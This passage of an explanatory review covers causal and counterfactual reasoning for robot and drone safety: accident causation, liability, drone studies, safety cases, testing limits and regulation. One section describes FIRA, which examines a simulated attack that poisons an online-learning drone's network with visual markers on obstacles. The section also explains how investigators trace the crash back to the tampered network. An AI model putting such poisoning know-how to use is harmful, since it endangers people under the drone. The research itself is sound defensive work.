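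The drone can choose a speed from the average loss rates without knowing which model is right. The difference matters when judging whether a pilot's choice caused a crash, or whether a new rule would make some flights worse. Slowing down never causes a loss in the first model, but in the second it causes one on 2.8% of all flights, even though it reduces losses overall. Those flights would have been fine at high speed.

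### A range instead of a single answer

If the data fit many causal models, one option is to report the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. For the drone in strong wind, 30% of fast flights and 10% of slow flights fail. If every flight that would fail at low speed would also fail at high speed, then a third (10/30) of the flights that fail at high speed would also have failed at low speed. If there is no such overlap, the share is zero. After the same calculation for calm air, the chance that the failed flight would also have failed at low speed lies between 0% and 40%.

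Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, give formulas for such bounds. A Markov decision process is like the POMDP that robots use for planning, except that the agent can see the full state. Because completely free bounds are often too wide to be useful, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions:

- **Monotonicity.** Observing an outcome cannot make that outcome less likely under a different action than it would otherwise have been. Nor can it make an outcome that was possible but did not occur more likely.
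- **Stability.** The outcome would have been different only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one.

For the drone, the formulas raise the lower limit to the ordinary loss rate of slow flight, which is 10% in strong wind and 1% in calm air. The chance that the drone would still have been lost in slow flight is then between 7% and 40%. Slow flight would therefore have had a 60% to 93% chance of saving the drone, so it would probably have helped whichever model is right.

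Engineers need to check these assumptions for each robot. Suppose that fast flights fail when they arrive before the morning mist has lifted, while slow flights fail when they are still out at dusk. A fast flight that failed probably set off early, so a slow flight in its place would have been less likely than usual to fail. In other cases an engineer may be able to narrow the range. For example, if slowing down can never cause a loss that fast flight would have avoided, the answer is exactly 40%.

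The fallen cube is an easier case. The model gives a 42% chance of failure from the original height and 9% from the lower one. At most 9/42, or 21%, of the failed drops would also have failed from the lower height, so using that height would have prevented at least 79% of the failures. If the model's probabilities are right, "too high" is a good explanation, even though a causal Bayesian network has no noise terms to infer.

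Lally and colleagues' October 2026 paper improves on their earlier work mainly by allowing for errors in the probabilities themselves. The drone's log has 180 losses in 600 fast flights in strong wind, and 240 in 2,400 slow ones. Using 95% confidence intervals for both rates widens the range for strong wind from 10–33% to about 9–43%. More flights would narrow it back towards 10–33%, but no further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the unknown noise.

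Their experiments show the same limit. In a simulated grid, they asked how well a good policy would have done in place of the poor one that produced the recorded runs. The average bounds on its score were 183 to 398 when they estimated the probabilities from 10,000 runs, and 241 to 389 when they estimated them from a million. Even with the exact probabilities, the bounds were still 249 to 387.

The method can also find the smallest number of actions that would have to change for the agent to reach a required average score, even under the least favourable model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one move would have avoided the fire on most paths, but the agent still wouldn't have reached the goal. Changing two moves would have taken it to the goal on more than 60% of paths. The number of actions at fault therefore depends on whether the agent is judged on avoiding disaster or on completing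 the task.

Many earlier studies chose one way of sharing the noise, the Gumbel-max model. In Lally and colleagues' comparison, that model often gave too few changes. Its policies also did worse than policies based on the bounds when the true sharing was unfavourable. In one version of the grid, they averaged 227 points against 283 for the policies based on the bounds, although scores varied widely between runs. All the tests were in simulation, with a limited number of states that the agent could see in full. Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounders and partly visible surroundings to future work, so the method does not yet cover a drone that cannot measure the wind.

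### One physical situation, many actions

*WhatIf* proposes a way for robot arms that push and grasp objects to work out what would have happened if they had acted differently. After a push, a neural network would infer the physical conditions, including the objects' masses, the friction and any temporary disturbance. The system would then predict the result of every other candidate push under the same conditions. It would build a new causal graph for each action, because a grasp creates different contacts from a push. In each prediction, objects that neither the actual nor the alternative action touches, directly or through other objects, would keep the final positions the robot observed.

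The robot's choice of push was at fault if a different push would have succeeded; otherwise, the failure was unavoidable. For another attempt, the robot would keep its estimates of mass and friction but sample a new disturbance, because the old one will not recur. This is a sensible way to decide which noise two attempts share, but it is a modelling assumption that recorded data alone cannot confirm.

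The paper, from November 2026, presents a design with mathematical proofs and describes experiments that Yang and colleagues plan to run, but it reports no results. In the planned tests, they would return a simulator to an earlier state and rerun it with a different action and the same random numbers. This would show how well the system reproduces the simulator's counterfactuals. Those counterfactuals depend partly on how a programmer assigned the random numbers, a choice that has no equivalent for a real table and block.

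### Finding the cause of an accident

After an accident, investigators can use a causal model to examine the robot, even if the robot has no such model itself. They look for an actual cause, which is an event that brought about this particular outcome. For example, smoking causes cancer in general, but that does not establish that it caused a particular person's cancer.

Under the simplest test of causation, the but-for test, an event caused an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. The test can fail when there are two sufficient causes. If a drone's battery dies at the same moment as its motor seizes, removing either fault alone would not prevent the crash, so neither counts as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed more elaborate definitions that handle such cases by holding some of the other circumstances fixed, but these take much more computation.

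The test is harder to apply when chance is involved, because the same events can end in different ways. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) defines causes using probabilities. An event is a cause if it can occur and lead to the outcome, and if the outcome is less likely in comparable cases without it. In the paper's example, a car in a valley has to build up enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. After its first move, it is equally likely to be in a slower or a faster state. The paper's figures imply that it fails 69% of the time from the slower state and 30% from the faster one, so being in the slower state is a cause of failure. This does not establish whether a particular failed run would have succeeded from the faster state, which is a counterfactual question like the one about the drone.

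Their program searches for such causes, and they tried it on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The program takes the probabilities of moving between states as given. If these are frequencies from recorded runs, a hidden confounder could make a harmless event look like a cause.

Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the but-for test to road traffic. They write the equations by hand from what engineers already know about how vehicles plan, steer and accelerate, rather than trying to discover the causal graph from traffic data, which had proved difficult in their earlier benchmark. Each vehicle is a separate module, so the model can add or remove vehicles as they enter or leave the scene.

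Howard and Kunze tested the model on one crash, which they created by changing one driver's action in real motorway recordings. In the altered scene, one car moves into a lane where a second car has already begun to brake, and the two collide. The program replays the scene, removing one action at a time. If the first car had stayed in its lane, there would have been no crash. If the second had not braked, it would have hit a different vehicle. This collision needed both actions, so the but-for test alone does not separate the two drivers. Howard and Kunze conclude that the first driver appears more at fault because the second had no safe alternative. They present this as an analysis of decisions, and leave legal blame to be decided by the law and the circumstances of each case.

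### Dividing the liability

In *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), an interview in the University of Bern's online magazine uniaktuell, the computer scientist Sebastiano Panichella says that responsibility usually falls on people, for example because a user misused the machine or the manufacturer designed it badly. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss adds that autonomy alone does not make a machine responsible. It would also have to understand the consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she doubts that current systems do.

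A manufacturer that has to pay for an accident may want to recover some of the money from its suppliers. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a formula that the companies could write into their contracts. The method replaces a component in the causal model with one that works exactly to specification. If that prevents the failure, the component was a but-for cause. If no single replacement prevents it, the method looks for the smallest groups of components that would prevent it if replaced together.

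One example is an emergency braking system with a speedometer, a radar and a control unit. The radar's output rises as an obstacle gets closer, and the control unit multiplies this output by the speed to set the braking force. All three components are faulty, and the brakes cannot withstand a force of 250 or more.

| Component repaired | Speed reading | Radar reading | Braking force |
|---|---|---|---|
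| None | 20 | 20 | 420 |
| Speedometer | 10 | 20 | 220 |
| Radar | 20 | 10 | 220 |
| Control unit | 20 | 20 | 410 |

Repairing either sensor would have prevented the failure, so each is a cause, and their suppliers share the liability equally. The control unit was also out of specification, but repairing it would have made almost no difference, so its supplier pays nothing.

In another example, with smaller errors and some tolerance, the force is 326 and falls below the limit of 250 only if both sensors are repaired. To find one sensor's share, the method repairs the other and measures how far the force still exceeds the limit. With only the radar repaired, the force is 297.5, so the speedometer accounts for an excess of 47.5. With only the speedometer repaired, the force is 262, so the radar accounts for 12. As percentages of the total, the shares are about 80% for the speedometer and 20%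 for the radar.

Aryan and colleagues compared their formula with Shapley values, a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint result. They tested both on randomly generated linear systems of 5 to 14 components, with 1,000 systems of each size. The two methods gave the same shares in at least three quarters of cases, and their formula was much faster for larger systems. When they applied the formula to groups of up to three components, the results still differed substantially in up to 7.3% of systems. They did not try the formula on a real accident.

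The formula also needs a precise specification for every component, so that the model can compute what a correct component would have done. A speedometer has one, but a neural network that decides when to brake usually does not. Aryan and colleagues leave manufacturers' design flaws to future work. If every component met its specification and the car still crashed, their method would find no cause among the components, even if a specification was at fault.

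## What has been shown on drones?

A wheeled robot can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a drone has to stay in the air. Wind pushes it around even when its commands are correct. Its battery limits how long it can fly and how much computing equipment it can carry, and if it falls, it may hit someone.

Researchers have used causal ideas to help drones plan routes, avoid obstacles and recognise objects, and to investigate drone failures. Most of this work used simulators or recorded data. Physical drones have flown with a type of neural network that its developers described as causal, but no drone in these studies chose its route with an explicit causal graph.

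### A mine with nowhere safe to land

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that surveys freshly blasted tunnels, which are too dangerous for people to enter. Satellite positioning does not work underground. A flight lasts 15 minutes at most, and any extra equipment shortens it. If the drone loses contact with its pilot, it cannot just land where it is, because its lithium battery could ignite methane or coal dust and nobody could safely fetch it.

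The Oxford Robotics Institute's *UAV Hackathon* page lists further problems in a salt and potash mine. Turning a corner can cut the radio link. Salt dust sticks to the propellers and covers the sensors, and a draught can start without warning when somebody opens a ventilation barrier. Crews turn off the main ventilation to give the drone calmer air, but methane can then build up quickly. The drone's natural return point is near people, heavy machinery and electrical equipment.

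Cannizzaro, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones*, proposed a causal system to bring such a drone home after it loses its pilot's signal. It has three parts:

1. CAR-DESPOT, the planner from the grid with the magnet, chooses the route using a structural causal model that experts have written in advance.
2. A second program revises the model during the flight. It generates altered versions, for example one with a new gust of wind, and works out how well each explains the latest sensor readings. It keeps the most probable versions and uses the best one.
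3. After the flight, a third program answers questions about what happened. It looks for the variable most likely to have been both necessary and sufficient for the outcome.

An invented example shows how the second part would work. Suppose the original model predicts no sideways drift, give or take 10 cm, and the drone drifts 30 cm. An altered model includes a gust and predicts 30 cm of drift, with the same spread. If both spreads follow a normal distribution, the measured drift is about 90 times as likely under the altered model. If the probability of a gust was 5% before the measurement, it is 83% afterward.

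A propeller clogged with salt could cause the same drift, though, and this reading alone would not distinguish it from a gust. The drone could test for this by turning round. A gust would keep pushing it in the same compass direction, while the pull from a weak propeller would turn with the drone. The proposal does not include such experiments, and each one would use battery power.

Cannizzaro and colleagues hoped to revise the model within seconds by ignoring delayed effects and assuming normally distributed noise. Planning would probably have been slower. CAR-DESPOT took 150 seconds per move on its small grid, and at that rate a drone could make six moves in a 15-minute flight.

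### What became of the planned tests

The team planned to test the system in a simulated mine, then on a real drone in a laboratory mock-up, and finally on recordings from a working salt mine. The main measure would be how often the drone got home from random starting positions. To test the explanations, the team would deliberately cause failures and see whether the program identified them.

These results do not seem to have been published. Five teams, made up of 34 people from York and Oxford, worked on the problem in a 2023 competition. According to the University of York's *Assuring the safe autonomy of drones in challenging frontiers* (2023), the organisers built an artificial mine with four corridors, where teams could try a physical flight after testing their software in simulation. Ryan and colleagues describe the winning team's method, which records the pilot's commands and reverses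 them, without using a causal model. The drone drifted off course in simulation, so the team put more emphasis on tracking its position by landmarks.

*Aloft* (Imrie, Howard and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated version of the mine, released for other researchers to use. All four people who wrote the proposal also worked on it. The supplied controller follows waypoints and steers around obstacles. If the camera detects a person, the drone flies more slowly for the rest of the journey, in case the person is still nearby but out of view. In sample runs, the drone took 57 seconds to return when a simulated person was present and 35 seconds when nobody was. *Aloft* mentions causal modelling only as something users could add, but it does give a plausible confounder for a causal model to handle, salt on the rotors, which could affect both the drone's sensing and its planning.

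Later work went in other directions. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) presents a way to generate safety tests for a mine drone. The record of Cannizzaro's thesis lists three resulting papers, which do not include the mine proposal. Howard's thesis is about road vehicles.

### Removing the background

Drones that learn to fly in one place often do worse in another, because their networks rely on incidental features of the first. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *UAV Collision Avoidance in Unknown Scenarios with Causal Representation Disentanglement*, try to remove those features before the controller sees them. They start from an existing system that compresses each image from a depth camera into a list of numbers. The controller learns by trial and error to fly using these numbers, the drone's speed and the position of its target. Fan and colleagues divide the list into three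 parts:

- Z₁ has 8 numbers, for background that is irrelevant to the task.
- Z₂ has 6 numbers, for things that matter but differ between places, such as the arrangement of obstacles.
- Z₃ has 42 numbers, for things that matter everywhere, such as the distance to an obstacle.

To produce this division, they add noise or blur to the training images and penalise the network when Z₃ changes as a result. With C kinds of distortion, the penalty is

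(1/C) Σᵢ ‖z₃ − z₃,ᵢ‖²

where z₃ comes from the original image and z₃,ᵢ from the image with distortion i. The controller receives Z₂ and Z₃ but not Z₁.

The drones trained in a simulated playground with no obstacles except each other. In the main test, eight drones started on a circle with a 16 m radius in a simulated forest, and each had to reach the opposite side.

| System | Runs in which all eight arrived | Individual drones that arrived |
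|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | 87.7% |
| Original with varied training images (AutoAugment) | 53.4% | 90.6% |
| Best rival method (CRL) | 71.1% | 94.5% |
| Three-part split, without Z₁ | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| Three-part split, with Z₁ | 11.7% | 78.4% |

The first column magnifies the differences. If each drone independently had an 87.7% chance of arriving, all eight would arrive in only 35% of runs. The improvement is still large, as the share of drones that failed to arrive dropped from 12.3% to 1.1%.

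The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the causal part, since they differ in whether the controller receives Z₁, the supposedly irrelevant features. But comparing them probably exaggerates the benefit, because the split system with Z₁ did much worse than the original system, which never separated its features. Training may concentrate misleading information in Z₁, so that a controller given Z₁ relies more heavily on that information. The best rival's 71.1% is a fairer comparison.

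It is also doubtful that the method identifies causes. Fan and colleagues treat noise and blur as interventions on the background alone, but both also change how obstacles look. The penalty therefore favours features that stay the same under noise and blur, whether or not they matter for a collision. Their proof that the three parts can be recovered assumes enough variety among scenes and rewards, which they do not test in their experiments.

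With 14 drones, all of them arrived in 85.4% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the original system. But only 88.2% of individual drones arrived, which implies that a failed run lost about 11 of the 14 on average. In the main test, which used eight drones, a failed run lost one or two. The paper does not discuss this difference, although it matters for the safety of people below. All the flights were simulated, and none tested whether the drones avoid people.

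### Recognising objects from the air

The same object can look very different depending on the drone's height and the light. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Causal Reasoning for UAV Object Detection*, treat these imaging conditions as a confounder. Their system builds a dictionary of conditions, estimates how common each one is, and applies the adjustment formula from the example of the drone in the wind. Here the imaging conditions replace the wind, the object's appearance replaces the speed, and the type of object replaces the outcome. Li and colleagues report better results than previous methods on several public datasets. These tests measured recognition in existing images, not how a drone flies when it relies on the detector.

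In choosing a speed, the formula was used to predict the effect of an action, but the detector does not control how anything looks, so it has no such effect to predict. When it examines a photograph taken at dusk, averaging over noon and fog could discard useful information. The average may still help if the training data contain accidental links, for example if most of the pictures taken at dusk happen to show car parks. Crediting the improvement to the causal part would require comparing the full system with an otherwise identical one that lacks the adjustment, because Li and colleagues also changed the detector to match images with written descriptions, which could raise scores by itself.

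### Are liquid networks causal?

Researchers at MIT took a different approach, claiming that a type of network could pick up the causal structure of a flying task without anybody drawing a graph. Liang and colleagues still count such continuous-time networks among the causal methods for navigation. They are also called liquid networks, because the speed at which their internal units respond changes with the input. In one version, each unit h follows the equation

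dh/dt = −(1/τ + f) h + f A

where τ and A are constants and f is a learned function of the input and the network's current state. The unit's response time is 1 / (1/τ + f). If τ is one second, the unit responds in one second when f is 0 and in a fifth of a second when f is 4.

This equation lets a network adjust how quickly it reacts, but it does not distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. A liquid network trained on the pilots' log without the wind column would predict that fast flight is safer, as would any other accurate predictor.

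Later flight research supports the weaker claim that liquid networks are robust. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024) describes policies that learn by copying demonstrations and then transfer to real flight. They use a faster variant called CfC, which had done better than other networks on flight tasks outside its training conditions. This robustness is useful, but it doesn't show that the network has learned causes. Richens and Everitt proved that robustness implies a causal model only for an agent that copes with every local intervention, which is far more than a few changes of scenery. A more direct test would change one thing at a time, to check that the drone's commands change when the target moves but not when the background is repainted.

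Recent papers make more modest claims. *LNN-Fly* (2026) presents liquid networks as a way to avoid obstacles despite timing mismatches. *LiquidMPPI* (Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan, 2026) uses them to predict how a small quadcopter, the Crazyflie, will move. The controller tests many sequences of commands on the predictor, combines them with more weight on the better ones, and carries out only the first command of the combined sequence before starting again. On a physical Crazyflie following a fast, wavy path, a CfC network with eight units had about 19% less position error than an LSTM, an older type of network.

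Both networks used the same controller settings, so this is a reasonable comparison of network types, but it does not test causal learning. Some of the training data came from switching the commands up and down in a pseudo-random pattern. Like choosing the drone's speed by coin toss, this meant either type of network could learn the commands' effects. The flights measured how closely the drone kept to a set path, not how it behaved around people.

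### A fault that came first

In *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Rawal (2026) looked for causal relations in the records of a real flight during which experimenters induced an engine failure. Rawal used the PC algorithm, which removes arrows using the same kind of independence test as PCMCI. In the resulting graph, one path to engine failure runs from the throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude, and another starts from instability in roll and yaw.

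Both paths wrongly end at the failure. The experimenters caused the failure, so falling airspeed and altitude were much more likely to be its effects than its causes. At most, the experimenters may have waited for a safe altitude, in which case an arrow from altitude to failure would describe their decision and not the engine. A method that used the order of events could have ruled out supposed causes that appeared only after the failure.

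Some of the other arrows were built in. The records contained no measurements of lift or thrust, so Rawal calculated them:

lift = airspeed² × sin(pitch)

thrust = 0.5 × throttle + 0.5 × commanded airspeed

The arrows from airspeed to lift and from throttle to thrust therefore repeat these formulas. Rawal also left out arrows that contradicted known physics. Rawal did not compare the graph with any other method of diagnosis, calls the results preliminary, and acknowledges that they come from a single failure on one aircraft. The causal analysis was done after the flight, so it had no part in flying the drone.

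### Tracing a crash to a learned model

An attacker can exploit drones that keep learning while they fly. In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues simulate an attack that deliberately creates causal confusion. The attacker puts a visual marker on obstacles below a drone's path. The distance sensor correctly detects a clear path ahead while the marker is in the camera's view, so the drone learns to treat the marker as a sign of a clear path. Later it fails to recognise a marked obstacle in front of it.

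If the drone crashes out of reach, investigators have only the copy of its network from before the flight. FIRA is a method for working out whether the updated network was responsible:

1. Before the flight, a program analyses the drone's software and draws a graph of which modules send data to which. Groups of neurons inside the learned network are also part of the graph.
2. During the flight, the drone sends home the most important module messages and network updates that fit through its radio link.
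3. After a crash, the program starts from the first abnormal motor command and traces the data back through the modules that were active.
4. If the trail includes the learned network, the program rebuilds the network from the updates and tests it for signs of tampering.

Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes, covering four missions, four versions of autopilot software and three radio speeds. FIRA identified the network as the cause in 46 cases, or 95.8%. But a tampered network caused all 48 crashes, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The tests included no crashes caused by wind, a flat battery or a broken motor, which are the explanations an investigator would most need to rule out.

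Sending more data can make FIRA's diagnosis worse. In one of its two misses, FIRA failed to detect the tampering when the radio could send 0.2 megabits per second, although it detected it at 0.1 and 0.3. Huang and colleagues explain that the extra neurons sent at 0.2 mostly behaved normally and masked the suspicious ones.

The arrows in FIRA's graph represent the flow of data. A trail from the network to the motors shows that the network could have affected the crash, but does not show that the drone would have survived without the tampering. In the simulator there is good reason to think it would have, because Huang and colleagues first checked that the drones could complete their missions. Investigators of a real crash could not fly the same mission again in the same wind, so they would need a counterfactual model of the flight, with equations for the weather and the aircraft as well as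 the software.

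## What must be shown before such a machine works around people?

Before a robot or drone works near people, its makers have to argue that an accident is unlikely enough, usually in a safety case. Researchers at the University of York have published two guides to building one. SACE covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers the parts built with machine learning. If the robot acts on a causal model, its makers have to justify that model as well as hardware such as the brakes.

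### From a hazard to a requirement

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It divides this into a claim about the system's operational design domain and a claim about what happens if the system leaves that domain. Engineers keep dividing the claims until each is small enough for a test report, an analysis or an expert review to support it.

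The guide leaves the required level of safety for others to decide. The UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

Assuring the safety of the hospital robot that has to brake on wet floors would begin with a description of what the robot does by itself and where. A description that lists only "walls" and "doors" would not distinguish the glass ones, which a laser scanner may fail to detect, but too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Even a good description of an open setting such as a city street leaves out some scenarios, because there are too many to list.

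The engineers then look for hazards at each point where the robot has to make a decision. They combine what is really there with what the robot believes and what it could do. Part of SACE's analysis for a robot that may have an object in its path looks like this:

| Object in the path | Robot believes there is one | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep the same path and speed | Collision |
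| Yes | Yes | Slow down on the same path | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | May block the way |
| Yes | No | Keep the same path and speed | Collision |
| No | No | Keep the same path and speed | Safe |

The fifth row is a failure of perception. In the first row, an error in the robot's causal model could do harm. The hospital robot might see a person but brake too late because its model predicts that it can stop within one metre, when it needs two on the wet floor. Engineers may use their own causal graph to find such combinations of conditions.

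For each hazard, engineers set a requirement for the whole robot, such as stopping before it reaches anyone in its path. They then work out what each part must do to meet it. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.4 seconds to react, it covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake. If it then needs two metres to stop on a wet floor, it must detect people at least 2.6 metres away. That figure depends on the tyres and the floor, so a new floor polish could make it wrong even if every part of the robot works. SACE requires engineers to document and check their assumptions about such conditions.

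The second half of the safety case, about leaving the domain, is harder for an autonomous machine than for one with an operator. The robot has to notice that it has reached the boundary, often with imperfect sensors. In one SACE example, a drone may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but its software uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h to leave a margin. The safety case must also justify what the drone does next, since a drone blown out to sea by a storm should not just land. Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over an automated car.

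### Parts that learned from data

A requirement such as "detect people at 2.6 metres" is still too vague for training a neural network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to make such requirements precise. Their example is a car that has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The detector must recognise whether anyone is in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and locate features to within five pixels. It must do both in any lighting the car will encounter and whatever the person's pose.

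Accuracy does not measure danger directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and misreading it as 70 mph each count as one error, but the second is much more likely to cause a crash. Engineers therefore have to explain why a given level of accuracy makes the hazard acceptably rare.

AMLAS next requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, images are irrelevant if the camera was at the wrong height, and incomplete if they were all taken at noon. Labels can matter as much as the images. In one study that the guide cites, a medical model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The guide also describes a kidney-failure model with poorly balanced training data, 93.6% of which came from men. Engineers also keep a separate set of data for the final verification.

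These checks might not have caught the fault in the pilots' log that made fast flight look safer. The log came from the right drone in the right place, covered both speeds and recorded every loss correctly. The completeness check would have exposed the missing wind column if the engineers had listed wind among the conditions that vary, but the log could have passed if nobody had thought of it. The four requirements do not cover who chose the recorded actions or what those people knew, and both are needed to tell a correlation from an effect.

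AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. One difficulty is that the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores, so the choice of reward also changes the training data. The extension had not yet been tried on a physical robot.

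### How much to trust a test score

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%. The method divides this evidence into belief that the detector will find a cone, disbelief, and uncertainty:

belief = 2,334 / 2,442 = 95.58%

disbelief = 106 / 2,442 = 4.34%

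uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 = 0.08%

The extra 2 in the denominator allows for the limited number of cases. It hardly matters here, but with only ten cones it would make the uncertainty 17%.

The 0.08% reflects only the size of the test. If some labels are wrong, or the images differ from those the detector will process in use, adding more images of the same kind does not help. The paper therefore adds uncertainty to account for doubts about data quality.

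Suppose, for example, that a detector has to find at least 98% of objects, and that its measured recall is 99.5%. To allow for doubts about the labels and the sampling, its makers take 1.5% of the weight away from the measurement and treat that part as a coin toss:

0.985 × 99.5% + 0.015 × 50% = 98.76%

The fall more than doubles the expected number of missed objects, from 5 in every 1,000 to more than 12. The range of plausible values also widens. In the scheme used for the cones, an uncertainty of 1.5% corresponds to a test on only about 130 objects, and the 95% lower bound is then about 97%, below the target.

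The size of the allowance is a judgement. If it were 0.5% instead of 1.5%, the estimate would be 99.25% and the lower bound just over 98%, so two reviewers with the same test results could disagree about whether the detector passes. If the allowance is written down, they can at least see why they disagree.

### Why testing alone falls short

Even perfect data can't make a short test informative about rare accidents. Suppose that the target is at most one collision per m kilometres. A car that only just misses this target would still have a chance of about

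e^(−d/m)

of driving d kilometres without a collision. To claim with 95% confidence that the car meets the target, its makers need this chance to be 5% or less. This requires d to be at least m × ln 20, or about three times m. For a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, the car has to drive some 11.5 million km without a collision. At 50 km/h, day and night, that would take one car more than 26 years. If one collision happens along the way, the distance needed rises to about 18.3 million km.

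Waymo's driverless taxis have gone much further than that. The company has published safety data on well over 100 million driverless miles (more than 160 million km) and found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo could collect this data only after the cars were on public roads without drivers, so the decision to put them there had to rest on other evidence.

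The same calculation applies to indoor robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended in 99% of its movements would still make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements a day. Suppose a care home will accept at most one dangerous mistake a year from a robot. To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets this limit, it would have to work for three years without such a mistake. A fleet of 1,095 identical robots could accumulate the same operating time in one day, but would encounter few of the situations that arise over a year.

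The physical trials of causal planners are tiny by this standard. The robot in the laboratory corridor made only 30 runs with corrections from a causal model. Even if all 30 had passed without an accident, the true accident rate could still have been almost one run in ten. Trials of that size can be enough to find that a method works badly, but not to show that it is safe around people.

The calculation also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. After a software update, the earlier kilometres count only if someone can show that the update did not make the machine more dangerous. This is a problem for a robot that updates its causal model at each new site, as the crowd-avoiding robot did.

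Simulation can cover many more kilometres and include situations too dangerous to stage with real people. But the results hold only for the behaviour programmers put in, as with the simulated pedestrians who always obeyed the robot's light. One partial remedy is to feed recordings from real sensors into the simulation.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the robot always satisfies some property, such as never exceeding a speed limit near a person. The proof covers every state in the model, which no set of tests can do. However, somebody still has to show that the model matches the robot and its surroundings, and that the property correctly expresses the meaning of the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems and recommend combining them with testing.

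A causal model could reduce testing if it correctly identified which conditions affect the risk. Engineers could then concentrate on wet floors, for example, and ignore the colour of the walls. But they would first need evidence that wall colour does not affect the risk, because if the causal graph wrongly omitted that arrow, they would skip tests that could reveal a hazard.

### Standards and law for robots

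None of the main rules for robots requires a causal model. Many come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as factory arms. Its first part excludes airborne robots, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), so it covers neither the hospital robot nor the drone. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition spells out functional-safety requirements that the previous edition only implied. Functional safety concerns the parts that must work when something goes wrong, such as an emergency stop. The new edition also brings in requirements for robots that share tasks with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial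 robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

The hospital robot fits better under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, as long as it only makes deliveries and has no medical function. The current edition dates from 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft takes account of the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety.

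Walking robots need different rules, partly because cutting the power may make them fall on somebody. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft. It would not cover a walking robot in a hospital or a home. ISO's summaries of these standards mention neither learning software nor causal models.

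EU law is more specific about software that changes itself. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that may arise as the software evolves in the way the manufacturer intended. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system based on machine learning that performs a safety function.

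Whether the stricter rules apply therefore depends largely on what the learning part does. A crowd forecast that only helps a robot choose routes would probably not count as a safety function if a separate, fixed system stops the robot before it hits anyone. If the robot relies on a learned causal model to decide when to brake, the stricter rules are much more likely to apply.

The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

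The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. Their makers must limit the risk that biased outputs are fed back as inputs and distort later learning. Changes that a maker planned and had assessed in advance need no new assessment. For the crowd-avoiding robot, this rule would favour a fixed graph with stated limits on how far its probabilities can change.

Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The maker may choose how to establish the link, and the Act does not require a causal model.

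### Rules for drones

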